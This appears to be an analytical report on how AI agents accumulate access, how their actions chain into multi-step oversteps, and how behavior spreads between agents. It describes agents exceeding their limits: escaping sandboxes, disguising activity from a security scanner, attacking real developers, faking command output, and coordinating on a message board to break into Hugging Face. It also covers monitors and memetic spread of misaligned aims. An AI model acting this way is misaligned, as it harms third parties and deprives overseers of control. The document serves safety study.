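Suppose an agent asks for more access in half of its runs and for less in the other half. In one run, a user lets it write to a database, and the system stores the approval as a rule that applies until somebody deletes it. In the next run, the agent asks only to read the database, but that restraint lasts only for the session, while the stored rule remains. After 100 runs, as many as 50 rules could be in force. The agent's requests were balanced, so the growth comes from how the system stores approvals.

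When nothing takes gains back, they accumulate through a ratchet effect, and some historians describe government growth after crises in much the same way. Access also accumulates, to a lesser extent, because an agent can't give up access it doesn't have. If each action is equally likely to gain or lose one unit of access, an agent that starts with none will have about 80 units on average after 10,000 actions.

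### What persists and what lapses

Permissions, stored credentials, scheduled jobs and background programs generally last until somebody removes them, while login sessions, budgets that reset and temporary machines end by themselves. For example, a login key that an agent adds in March still works in April, but its monthly budget resets and nothing carries over.

Some coding agents let users approve actions either for a session or permanently, so how long a gain lasts can depend on one click. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that "always allow" rules reduce interruptions but "silently widen the trusted surface", meaning the range of actions that nobody checks.

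An agent's changes to its own setup can persist too. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents fail. The agents ran around the clock on machines with permanent storage, and they could schedule jobs and edit their own instruction files. The system reloaded those files on every turn, so an edit made one day could affect what an agent did for the rest of the study. But the agents rarely used these features to keep working on their own unless somebody told them to, and scheduled jobs often failed to start.

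People who depend on an agent also make its gains last. If a sales team relies on a report that an agent compiles each morning using access it shouldn't have, removing the access also ends the report. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) attributes the survival of leaked passwords and keys to a similar problem, which is that teams can't replace them without risking outages.

### Stock and flow

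Let $S_t$ be the number of improperly held rights outstanding on day $t$, $a$ the number of new ones each day, and $c$ the daily correction rate. Then

$$S_{t+1}=S_t+a-cS_t$$

The stock grows until removals match new arrivals, at $S=a/c$. If a company starts 10,000 runs a day and 1 in 1,000 leaves an unrevoked right behind, it gains 10 rights a day. The stock settles at 500 if the company removes 2 percent of the outstanding rights each day, and at 10,000 if it removes 0.1 percent.

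| Time since the first run | Outstanding at 2% daily removal | Outstanding at 0.1% daily removal |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 227 | 296 |
| 1 year | 500 | 3,059 |
| 5 years | 500 | 8,389 |
| Eventually | 500 | 10,000 |

The two cases look similar after a month, but later the careful company's stock of gains stops growing while the other's keeps growing. Retraining the model could stop new gains, but it wouldn't remove old ones. If those shrank by 0.1 percent a day, half would still be there almost two years later.

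The totals are proportional to the trigger rate. The assumed rate of 1 in 1,000 lies between the rates from *SysAdmin* and from OpenAI's monitoring. At 1 in 330,000, the middle estimate for power-related alerts at OpenAI, the same company would end up with only 30 outstanding rights, even with a removal rate of 0.1 percent.

If the number of runs doubles once, the stock of rights eventually doubles. If runs double every year, the stock ends up doubling every year too, but most of the rights in it are recent. At 0.1 percent removal, a company growing this way would hold about 3,450 rights on the day it reached 10,000 runs. If the number of runs stopped growing that day, the stock would still climb toward 10,000 over the following years.

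The correction rate may also fall as the stock grows. Suppose reviewers can remove at most 15 rights a day. They can keep up with 10,000 runs a day, but 20,000 runs add 20 rights a day, so the stock grows by at least 1,800 a year and never levels off.

Figures from GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, suggest that real correction rates can be low. GitGuardian rechecked credentials it had found exposed and working in 2022. Four years later, 64 percent still worked, which is a removal rate of about 0.03 percent a day. At that rate, the company in the example would eventually hold about 33,000 rights. Publicly exposed credentials should be among the most urgent to remove, though some owners may not have known about the exposure.

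### Selection by persistence

Some rights are harder for people to remove than others, and these eventually make up most of the total. Suppose that half of the 10 new rights each day are of a kind that disappears at 2 percent a day, and the other half are of a kind that disappears at 0.1 percent. The number of rights levels off at 250 for the first kind and 5,000 for the second. The longer-lasting kind is then half of what agents create but about 95 percent of what an auditor would find.

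GitGuardian's data fit this pattern. It found that 23 percent of the credentials from 2025 had already stopped working. If 23 percent stopped working every year, only about 35 percent of the 2022 credentials would still work, but 64 percent do. Owners probably replaced the credentials that were easy to replace early and left the others. Owners may also have reacted faster in 2025 than in 2022, which would produce a similar gap even if all the credentials were equally easy to replace.

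Selection can act on whole agent setups as well. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 setups, half of which hand back their access after every task. These sometimes stall when they next need the access, so operators abandon 5 percent of them a month, compared with 1 percent of the setups that keep their access. After two years, about 146 of the setups that hand back access and 393 of those that keep it remain. Nearly three quarters of the surviving setups therefore keep their access, although nobody chose that result.

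Accumulation doesn't specifically favor dangerous gains. A forgotten key to a test server may survive because it is worthless and nobody has a reason to look for it, while an audit is more likely to find a key to a payment system. A large stock of accumulated rights could therefore be mostly trivial. The exceptions are rights that survive because people depend on them.

### Accounts held by people and ordinary software

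Unused access was common in cloud computing before AI agents became widespread. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that more than 90 percent of identities (accounts belonging to people or programs) used less than 5 percent of their permissions. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, based on more than 500 risk assessments, found that identities used an average of 1 percent of their permissions. More than 60 percent had used none in the previous 90 days, and over 80 percent of software accounts were inactive, twice the share in 2021. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* found that identities used 2 percent of their permissions, and that half of the permissions were high-risk.

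A gap between granted and used permissions doesn't prove that access accumulated. An administrator who gives a new account every permission on its first day creates the same gap. The doubling of inactive software accounts is better evidence, because those accounts kept their access after they went inactive. Microsoft also sold a product for finding unused permissions, and organizations that ask for a risk assessment may not be typical.

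The age of access keys is a more direct measure. Among customers of the cloud monitoring company Datadog, the share of users on Amazon's cloud service (AWS) with keys more than three years old rose from 20 to 30 percent between 2023 and 2026 (*State of Cloud Security*, 2026). For software accounts on Google Cloud, the share rose from 17 to 29 percent. On Microsoft's service it peaked at about 17 percent in 2024 and then fell to 13.

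The share with keys more than one year old fell instead. In 2024, Datadog found such keys among 60 percent of AWS users, 62 percent of Google Cloud accounts and 46 percent of Microsoft applications. Mitchell (2025), in *Cloud security advances as ageing credentials put firms at risk*, reports 2025 figures of 59, 55 and 40 percent. A likely reason is that organizations were creating fewer long-lived accounts that would soon pass the one-year mark, while the oldest keys stayed. Because these are shares, not counts, the number of very old keys may not have risen.

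### Permissions granted to agents

Developers seldom write down what their agents may do. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) searched 10,008 code repositories and found explicit permissions in 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files, about 0.5 percent, compared with 33 percent of files that automate software building and testing. A missing declaration doesn't give an agent unlimited access, because the tool's own settings still apply, and an automated text search may have missed some declarations. But reviewers can't easily tell that an agent has too much access if nobody recorded how much it should have.

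Some users also become less careful about approving requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 percent approved requests by default. However, 22.4 percent refused to give blanket permission, and 76.6 percent looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If those answers are accurate, users stay most careful about the requests where a gain would matter most, but people tend to overestimate their own care.

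Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in actual use, people accept 93 percent of permission prompts and many set up blanket rules for convenience. The high acceptance rate could just mean that most requests are reasonable. Another Anthropic study, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users increasingly let Claude Code run without manual approval. New users did so in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic cautions that part of the shift may come from users adjusting the settings to suit them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks, so some may have replaced step-by-step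 approval with another kind of supervision.

Approval habits can cause harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some users turned it on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

An experiment with people from outside the software industry gives less support to the idea that standing permissions are the main problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants supervise a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of them outside its task. One group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. Of the 148 out-of-task actions that went ahead in that group, 15 ran automatically under "allow"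 rules, and participants approved the other 133 when asked. Most participants avoided permanent grants, but a single simulated day can't show how many would switch from "ask" to "allow" after months of prompts.

The user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. That reduces $a$ in the model by slowing new grants, but old permissions stay until somebody removes them. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), commercial agents do better than most academic proposals at letting users change permissions later. How often users do this determines $c$, and none of these figures measures it.

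A software company can also take back permissions on its users' behalf. When a user switches Claude Code to auto mode, in which a program, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions, Claude Code drops the blanket permission rules known to let the agent run any code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* extends this mode to most subscription plans, so one change to the product can undo many users' old choices.

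### Expiry by default

The most direct way to counter the ratchet is to make every grant expire after a fixed time unless somebody renews it. If 10 new grants appear each day and each lasts 30 days, there can't be more than 300 at once, even if nobody ever looks for them. The total still rises with the number of runs per day, but old grants no longer accumulate because nobody removed them.

Renewal can bring the ratchet back. If people renew 90 percent of the rights at every deadline without checking them, the average right lasts 300 days and the stock settles at 3,000. That is well below the 10,000 in the earlier example, but ten times what it would be if no rights were renewed.

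Organizations are adopting short-lived access unevenly. Datadog checked how automated jobs log in to the cloud at companies that use GitHub Actions, a service for building and releasing software automatically. On AWS, 54 percent of these companies used only credentials that expire quickly, up from 37 percent in 2024. The share was 22 percent on Google Cloud and 5 percent on Microsoft's Azure.

Defaults seem to matter a great deal. Azure creates long-lived keys automatically for its AI service, and 97 percent of the organizations using the service keep that setting. Among organizations that use Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock, only 17 percent use its long-lived keys. The comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that many customers would accept keys that expire if providers made them the default.

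Short-lived access also must not let an agent create long-lived access. For example, an agent could use a one-hour login to add a permanent key. Datadog recommends rules that block the creation of such keys. Expiring credentials doesn't remove other things that persist, such as an agent's edited instructions or a team's reliance on its work. An expiry rule also leaves existing keys in place unless the organization applies it to them, which may be why short-lived logins and very old keys have both become more common on AWS.

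## How heuristics chain into multi-step behavior within one run

An agent that uses a one-hour login to add a permanent key has taken two steps, and the first made the second possible. Longer sequences can form in the same way without the agent planning them.

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the record of the run so far, chooses an action, and receives a result, such as an error message or the contents of a file. The result is added to the record, which the model reads before its next action. The action may also change files, messages and permissions that the agent will come across later. Heuristics chain when the new situation resembles one that sets off another heuristic, so the agent takes another step and changes the situation again.

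### Six small repairs

Suppose a company asks an agent for a one-time summary of last month's orders.

1. The agent can't open the folder that holds the orders. It looks for another way in, finds a shared account in a settings file and uses it.
2. The shared account logs out every 30 minutes, so the agent creates an access key that doesn't expire.
3. The database is too busy during the day to finish the summary. The agent schedules the work for the night and sets it to repeat in case one attempt fails.
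4. The scheduled job can't find the key, so the agent saves a copy in a folder that many programs can read.
5. A notice warns that the server deletes unregistered jobs after a week. The agent adds its job to the list of exceptions.
6. The summary is finished, but the job still runs every night and sends a warning that it has nothing new to process. The agent turns the warnings off.

The company has its summary, but it also has a permanent key, an exposed copy of that key, and a pointless nightly job that the cleanup will skip and that no longer sends warnings. An investigator might well suspect that the agent wanted lasting access and hid its tracks. Yet each step responded to the problem just before it and relied on a habit that is often useful, such as saving a value that a program will need again. The agent never had to consider the combined effect of the six steps, and it would have done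 none of this if the folder had happened to be open.

### The arithmetic of chains

If each of the six steps had an independent 10 percent chance, all six would happen in $0.1^6$ of runs, or one in a million. But the steps in the example depend on each other, since the agent can't save a copy of a key that it never created. Let $p$ be the chance of the first step and $q$ the chance of each later step once the one before it has happened. The chance of a chain of $n$ steps is then

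$$p\,q^{\,n-1}$$

If the first step has a 10 percent chance ($p$) and each later step has a 70 percent chance once the previous one has occurred ($q$), the chance of all six steps is $0.1\times0.7^5$, or about 1.7 percent. Ten million runs would contain about 168,000 such chains, compared with ten if the steps were independent and each had a 10 percent chance. A developer who tested each habit in fresh runs, measured 10 percent every time and multiplied the results would underestimate the chance of the full sequence by a factor of about 17,000.

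A completed step could make the next one more likely in several ways. New access brings the agent into situations it would not otherwise have met. Language models also tend to continue the pattern of the text so far, so a model may be more likely to overstep if its transcript already contains oversteps. And as the transcript grows, the model may lose track of a limit set in its initial instructions.

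Steps can also occur together without one leading to the next. Suppose 2.3 percent of runs involve a task so difficult that the agent has a 95 percent chance of taking each step, compared with 8 percent in all other runs. Each step still happens in about 10 percent of runs overall, and about 1.7 percent of runs contain all six, the same share as in the chaining example. Preventing the third step would distinguish the two cases. In a chain, the later steps would then not happen, whereas if the difficult task is the cause, they would happen about as often as before.

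A chain can break if a person reads the log, the system refuses a command, or the agent runs out of budget. If such an interruption ends the chain permanently and has a chance $d$ of occurring between consecutive steps, the chance of reaching $n$ steps falls to $p\,[q(1-d)]^{n-1}$.

| Chance of interruption between steps | Runs with a chain of at least six steps | Chains of at least 20 steps in ten million runs |
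|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7% (1 in 60) | 1,140 |
| 10% | 1.0% (1 in 100) | 154 |
| 30% | 0.28% (1 in 350) | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0.05% (1 in 1,900) | 0.002 |

A 50 percent chance of interruption between steps makes six-step chains 32 times rarer and 20-step chains about 500,000 times rarer. This assumes interruptions are independent, which is optimistic because a reviewer who sees nothing wrong with one small repair will probably see nothing wrong with the next.

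Longer runs also give chains more opportunities to start, just as a rare action is more likely to occur across more runs.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models generally stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach, but this model often kept trying.

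In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on told participants to submit theirs on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and submitted its work publicly. In another case, a previously available resource was missing. The model began exploring its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines. OpenAI could find no good reason for this. In a third run with many stuck processes, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out first.

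The incidents with the missing resource and the stuck processes look like chaining because in each one the model met an obstacle and responded disproportionately. Both came from a replay in which OpenAI tested a new monitoring system on situations where the model had misbehaved before. The system missed both incidents, and OpenAI judged them low severity.

OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. The same is true of the order summary example. OpenAI's new monitor therefore reviews the whole run and can pause it until the user has looked at it. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember kept the new model within its limits for longer. It paused access to the model while it made these changes, and reported no serious circumvention in the several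 weeks after restoring it. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, so we can't estimate $p$ or $q$ from its account.

### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found longer sequences by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried, with AISI's authorization, to break into simulated computer networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous activity, and given the agents open internet access to download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no resulting harm.

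The most serious sequence began when a Mythos 5 agent, misled by coincidental matches in its search for information, mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). It then submitted harmful code to a real software project and used invented identities to vouch for it. When another user publicly challenged the code, the agent denied wrongdoing, replaced the harmful part with a new version and claimed to have corrected an accident. A human maintainer rejected the code.

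Mythos 5's 17 actions were clustered in nine of its 43 runs. If they had fallen at random, they would typically have occurred in about 14. AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity. The exact count means little, because it depends on where AISI divided a continuous sequence into separate actions. The runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

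Clustering also doesn't show that one step caused the next, because the steps can share a cause, like the difficult task in the arithmetic above. In a number of runs, the shared cause was a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. But some agents behaved this way even when they had all the instructions they needed.

AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in controlled simulations before its public release. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, getting harmful code into software that others use, in 29.2 percent of runs. The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The cyber classifiers were again off, and no live systems were involved. AISI says the main limitation is that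 the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

These percentages describe agents that started partway through. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news report on the tests, says that AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. The 29.2 percent is therefore closer to the chance that an agent continues the behavior than to the chance that it starts. If one run in 1,000 reached such a point unaided, the overall rate would be about one in 3,400.

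Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In those cases a habit of restraint became a step toward the attack, so asking first is a safeguard only if whoever replies has read the request.

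By contrast, in its own tests of realistic browsing and office work, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, including gaining excessive access. Both results can be true if Astra oversteps less often but goes further once it starts. In the six-step example, halving the chance of the first step to 5 percent while raising the chance of each later step to 85 percent would increase the share of runs that complete the chain from 1.7 to 2.2 percent.

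### The case for planning

These agents may have been planning how to complete a difficult task, and treating people and security rules as obstacles, rather than chaining heuristics. AISI favors this explanation for the incident in its July tests, and OpenAI similarly says that GPT-5.6 Sol took its two actions while looking for a path into the simulated network.

Some details are hard to explain without planning. In OpenAI's internal tests, the long-running model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised what the scanner was looking for, and wrote in its comments and reasoning that it did this to get past the scanner. According to Punto Informatico, Astra submitted harmless contributions before the harmful one. A harmless contribution gains nothing by itself, so the most likely reason to make one is to win a reviewer's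 trust for later.

Current models can sustain long, purposeful work. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The two successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and combined what they had learned from different systems. The median successful run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Safeguards were off and the network had no human defenders, but this matters little to whether the models can plan. However, the models were assigned the attack, so the result shows that they have this ability but not that the agents in the unsanctioned cases were using it.

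### Evidence that fits planning less well

In its October study of the Mythos 5 incident, AISI gave the model a summary of its actions so far, like those agents use when the full record is too long to reread, and let it continue. According to The Indian Express article *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The rate of attack didn't fall. When the researchers asked the model whether continuing would be harmful, it agreed that it would be but continued anyway.

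An agent planning to solve the test should lose interest in someone who has nothing to do with it. Mythos 5's persistence looks more like a course of action that continues despite new information. But the model often justified the attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, and a plan based on a false belief would also continue. AISI found that the model's mistakes about this always favored continuing the attack, and calls this motivated reasoning. That would be odd for a careful planner, which should sometimes err toward caution.

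*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in a similar replay by Anthropic, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Chaining predicts a high chance of continuing from a given point, but the replays don't show whether the earlier steps raised that chance. Testing this would require a comparison with a transcript in which the agent faced the same obstacle without having overstepped. The gap between models does show that the situation alone doesn't explain the 83 percent rate.

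A model's written reasoning is only a partial guide to how it chose its actions. In July AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating in cyber evaluations had tried to cheat, often without reasoning about it in the text they wrote before acting. That would fit a heuristic that needs no deliberation, but a model may also plan without writing the plan down.

Planning toward the task probably explains the most serious cases better than chaining does, especially where an agent prepared for a later step. The case for chaining is stronger for smaller incidents, such as the wandering between machines. Many runs could also mix the two. An agent might plan three or four steps at a time, then plan again from the resulting situation, so that a long sequence consists of short plans with no overall plan. Such an agent would often lose its way, which fits the finding by Hägele and colleagues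 that errors become less consistent in longer runs.

### Observations that would separate them

The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when somebody changes the run partway through. The table applies them to the order summary.

| Change to the run | Chaining | Planning toward the task |
|---|---|---|
| The server refuses to create the permanent key | The agent stops or reports the problem, unless the refusal sets off another habit | The agent looks for another way to finish the summary |
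| A colleague supplies the finished summary after the third step | The agent may go on repairing the nightly job whenever a warning appears | The agent stops, and might remove the job |
| Nothing has gone wrong yet | The agent takes no precautions | The agent may prepare for a problem it expects |

The most useful test is to give the agent the finished summary, though only one result would be informative. If the agent keeps extending its access after the task no longer needs it, planning toward the task can't be the reason. If it stops, planning and a simple habit of stopping when the work is done would explain that equally well. AISI's edited summaries come close to this test, but they changed what the model read about its target and left the task unfinished. An agent that kept securing access by new routes after the task had ended would fit neither explanation and would look more like it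 had a unified drive for power.

The distinction matters for prevention because the interruption table assumed that a blocked chain stays blocked. Suppose security measures stop half of all attempts, and an agent planning toward its task makes up to five independent attempts at each of the five obstacles between six steps. It would get past each obstacle about 97 percent of the time and clear all five about 85 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for an agent that gives up at the first refusal. OpenAI's earlier models mostly behaved like the agent that gives up, but the long-running one searched for an hour.

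## How behavior spreads between agents

A chain of steps ends when the agent's run ends, unless the agent leaves behind something that another agent finds, such as a saved access key, a note or an edited file. Separate instances can come to act together by using what others have left behind. They can also act together without any contact, because copies of one model respond similarly to similar situations.

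### Similar responses and shared records

When copies respond in the same way to a shared event, such as an outage, an outsider might suspect they had coordinated. Their actions also cancel out less than independent actions would, as in the earlier formula for correlated actions. But their gains stay separate as long as an agent at one company can't use what an agent at another has taken.

Agents on the same project often work from the same code, notes, message channels or stored memories, so one agent's behavior can spread to others. Suppose that in one of a company's 1,000 runs, an agent is denied access to some data, gets it through a shared account, and writes in the project notes that the data is available through that account. The next 200 agents read the note and use the account without ever being denied access. The model's heuristic hasn't become any stronger, but 201 runs now include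 improper access instead of one.

Let $R$ be the average number of later runs that pick up a behavior from each run that has it. If $R$ is below 1, each original case leads on average to a total of

$$1+R+R^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-R}$$

cases, including itself. That is 2 cases if $R$ is 0.5 and 10 if it is 0.9. If $R$ is above 1, the behavior can keep growing until it runs out of new agents to reach. At 1.1, each original case leads on average to about 117 new cases in the fiftieth round of copying, although many such chains would die out early by chance. A developer who tests each run from a clean starting state measures how often the behavior begins and learns nothing about $R$.

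### How a rare aim could become common

In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), Alex Mallen argues that memetic spread could turn an occasional problem into a consistent one. Memetic spread is the way a saying or a fashion passes from one mind to another. He is writing about AI systems with long-term memory, a store of information that many instances read from and write to over a whole deployment.

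In Mallen's example, an AI in some situations dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually responds in small, short-sighted ways, but occasionally it writes a prominent note in a memory that people can't read, to make future instances care more about the issue. Over many rounds of writing and reading, the concern could grow into a lasting aim, strong enough that the AI would try to take power over the developer, for instance by secretly altering the data that trains future models.

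He expects ambitious aims to spread best. An instance with a long-term aim that depends on influence has a reason to give other instances the same aim, because they will then work toward it, whereas an instance that only wants to finish its own task has little reason to change what others want. Many of these ambitious aims are dangerous. Testing before release could miss both the aims and their spread, because the aims might be rare or absent at that point, and testers can't easily reproduce a memory that has built up over months.

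In 2026, Mallen called spread during deployment the most plausible near-term route to AI that consistently works against its developers. A model that already had such an aim would need to hide it through most of its training and testing. In his account, there might be nothing to hide until an instance receives an unusually ambitious task in the real world. He still thinks this is quite unlikely with current models, which are unreliable and bad at stealth and long-term planning. He expects the risk to rise as those skills improve and as developers give agents more shared memory.

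Selection among memories is probably much weaker than selection in training, and this is the main reason to doubt the argument. Over many attempts, training can turn a behavior that scores slightly better into a strong habit. A note spreads only if a later instance reads it, accepts it and writes something similar. A model with mostly good values might ignore or report a note urging it to seek influence. People can also delete a memory or restart the model from its original state. But even with weaker selection than in training, an aim can spread if $R$ exceeds 1 for long enough, and nobody has measured $R$ for an aim of this kind.

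The argument also concerns aims, which heuristics lack. Mallen accepts that a trait could spread somewhat unintentionally, but he expects developers to build in protections against this, since the effects would be noticeable. That is less reassuring for the aggregation claim, because a note about a convenient account spreads because it is useful, and its effects may look like agents doing their jobs well.

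### Grok's name for itself

Mallen's real example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 it called itself "MechaHitler" for a time on the social network X, where it also posted antisemitic and racist material for several hours. Mallen interprets this as an odd trait spreading during deployment. Grok can read posts on X, so posts about the name could lead it to use the name again, which would produce more posts.

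The episode could have had other causes. Every reply came from the same model under the same general instructions, so a change to either could have affected all of them at once. Users who found the name funny also had a reason to prompt for it. Whatever the causes, Grok gained no access or resources, and people quickly noticed the behavior. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the spread of less noticeable habits that help agents finish their work.

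### Experiments on spread and on groups

A direct way to test for spread is to give a model a record of an earlier agent beginning to misbehave, and see whether the model continues the misbehavior, objects to it or ignores it. Researchers at AISI have done this with research sabotage, and their early results suggest that leading models sometimes continue it. The previous section described a related result, in which Mythos 5 carried on an attack from a summary of its own earlier actions. Such tests may exaggerate the problem if the model is playing along with an established role, or understate it if the model recognizes that the record is made up.

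In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a group as a disposition becomes more common in it. They simulated a community of 25 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each day, every agent chose one of three factories to work in, received an equal share of that factory's output and used up about one unit of resources. An agent that ran out left the community. Agents could send messages, give resources away and attack one another. From a list of ten values that psychologists use to study people, the researchers chose particular ones and used instructions to strengthen or weaken them in the agents.

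When Zhang and colleagues weakened benevolence in every agent, the population quickly collapsed. When they strengthened the desire for power in every agent, the population stayed low. They then varied the share of altered agents in steps of 25 percent. The outcome shifted abruptly when about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence, and when about three quarters had a stronger desire for power. They also report deception and power-seeking by individual agents when important values were missing.

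The researchers assigned the agents' values, so the experiment measures how a disposition's frequency affects the outcome, not whether the disposition spreads. The simulated world also had little spare capacity, since its factories could produce at most 25 units a day in total, and less in practice, while 25 agents used about 25. A richer community might have tolerated a larger number of selfish members. Still, the results suggest that the average rate of a behavior may be a poor guide to what a group will do, because the effect of one more power-seeking agent depends on how many the group already has.

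### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence of behavior spreading between agents in a real system comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, and it had disabled some safeguards to see their full ability. It had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another.

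The agents had started leaving messages before the attack. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent in a training run on May 12 needed a file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note on an internal server that agents used to install software: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. In early July the agents' heavy traffic brought the server down. OpenAI replaced it, erased the messages and resumed the tests on July 7.

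Agents had a new board by the next afternoon. That night another agent, unaware of the first board, started the one that most agents came to use. Agents still tended to make such records after the earlier one was erased. Training may partly explain this, since OpenAI trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, partly while the earlier board existed.

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board between July 8 and July 13. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

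OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so if there were at least 20,000, no more than 6 percent used the message board. Only one agent has to start a board, and the others only have to find it. If one agent in 10,000 would start a board, the chance that at least one of 20,000 does is about 86 percent. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

### The motive for the attack

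The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat, and the founder of the main board first used it to ask for help with one of these tasks.

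Within hours, agents on the board had learned to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked, and hoped to find records of earlier tests stored on Hugging Face. On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet. Early on July 11 it found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of other agents stopped what they were doing and joined in.

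Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| A broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
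| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 percent of the agents appeared to be motivated mainly by understanding the scorer or getting its code. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

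The agents' belief about the scorer was wrong. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated, without attacking a company as hundreds of them did. Any agent could have formed this belief on its own by reading the same paper, but agents also spread it on the board by warning newcomers that merely seeing a calculated flag would disqualify them.

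### Copies that cooperate

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The copies often came up with the same idea independently. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and about five hours later another did the same, apparently without seeing the first. At least three agents seem to have found ways to fake the recorded output of their own commands before another agent publicized a method that others adopted. Agents also understood messages that seemed to contain too little context to make sense. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the reader and writer were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

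Agents that had been working in parallel then began to work together through messages. An agent with the same task as the board's founder, but a much larger budget, took over the founder's notes and organized work for hundreds of others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that could be traced to this agent. Agents near the end of their budgets agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their chances, so that others could learn about the scorer.

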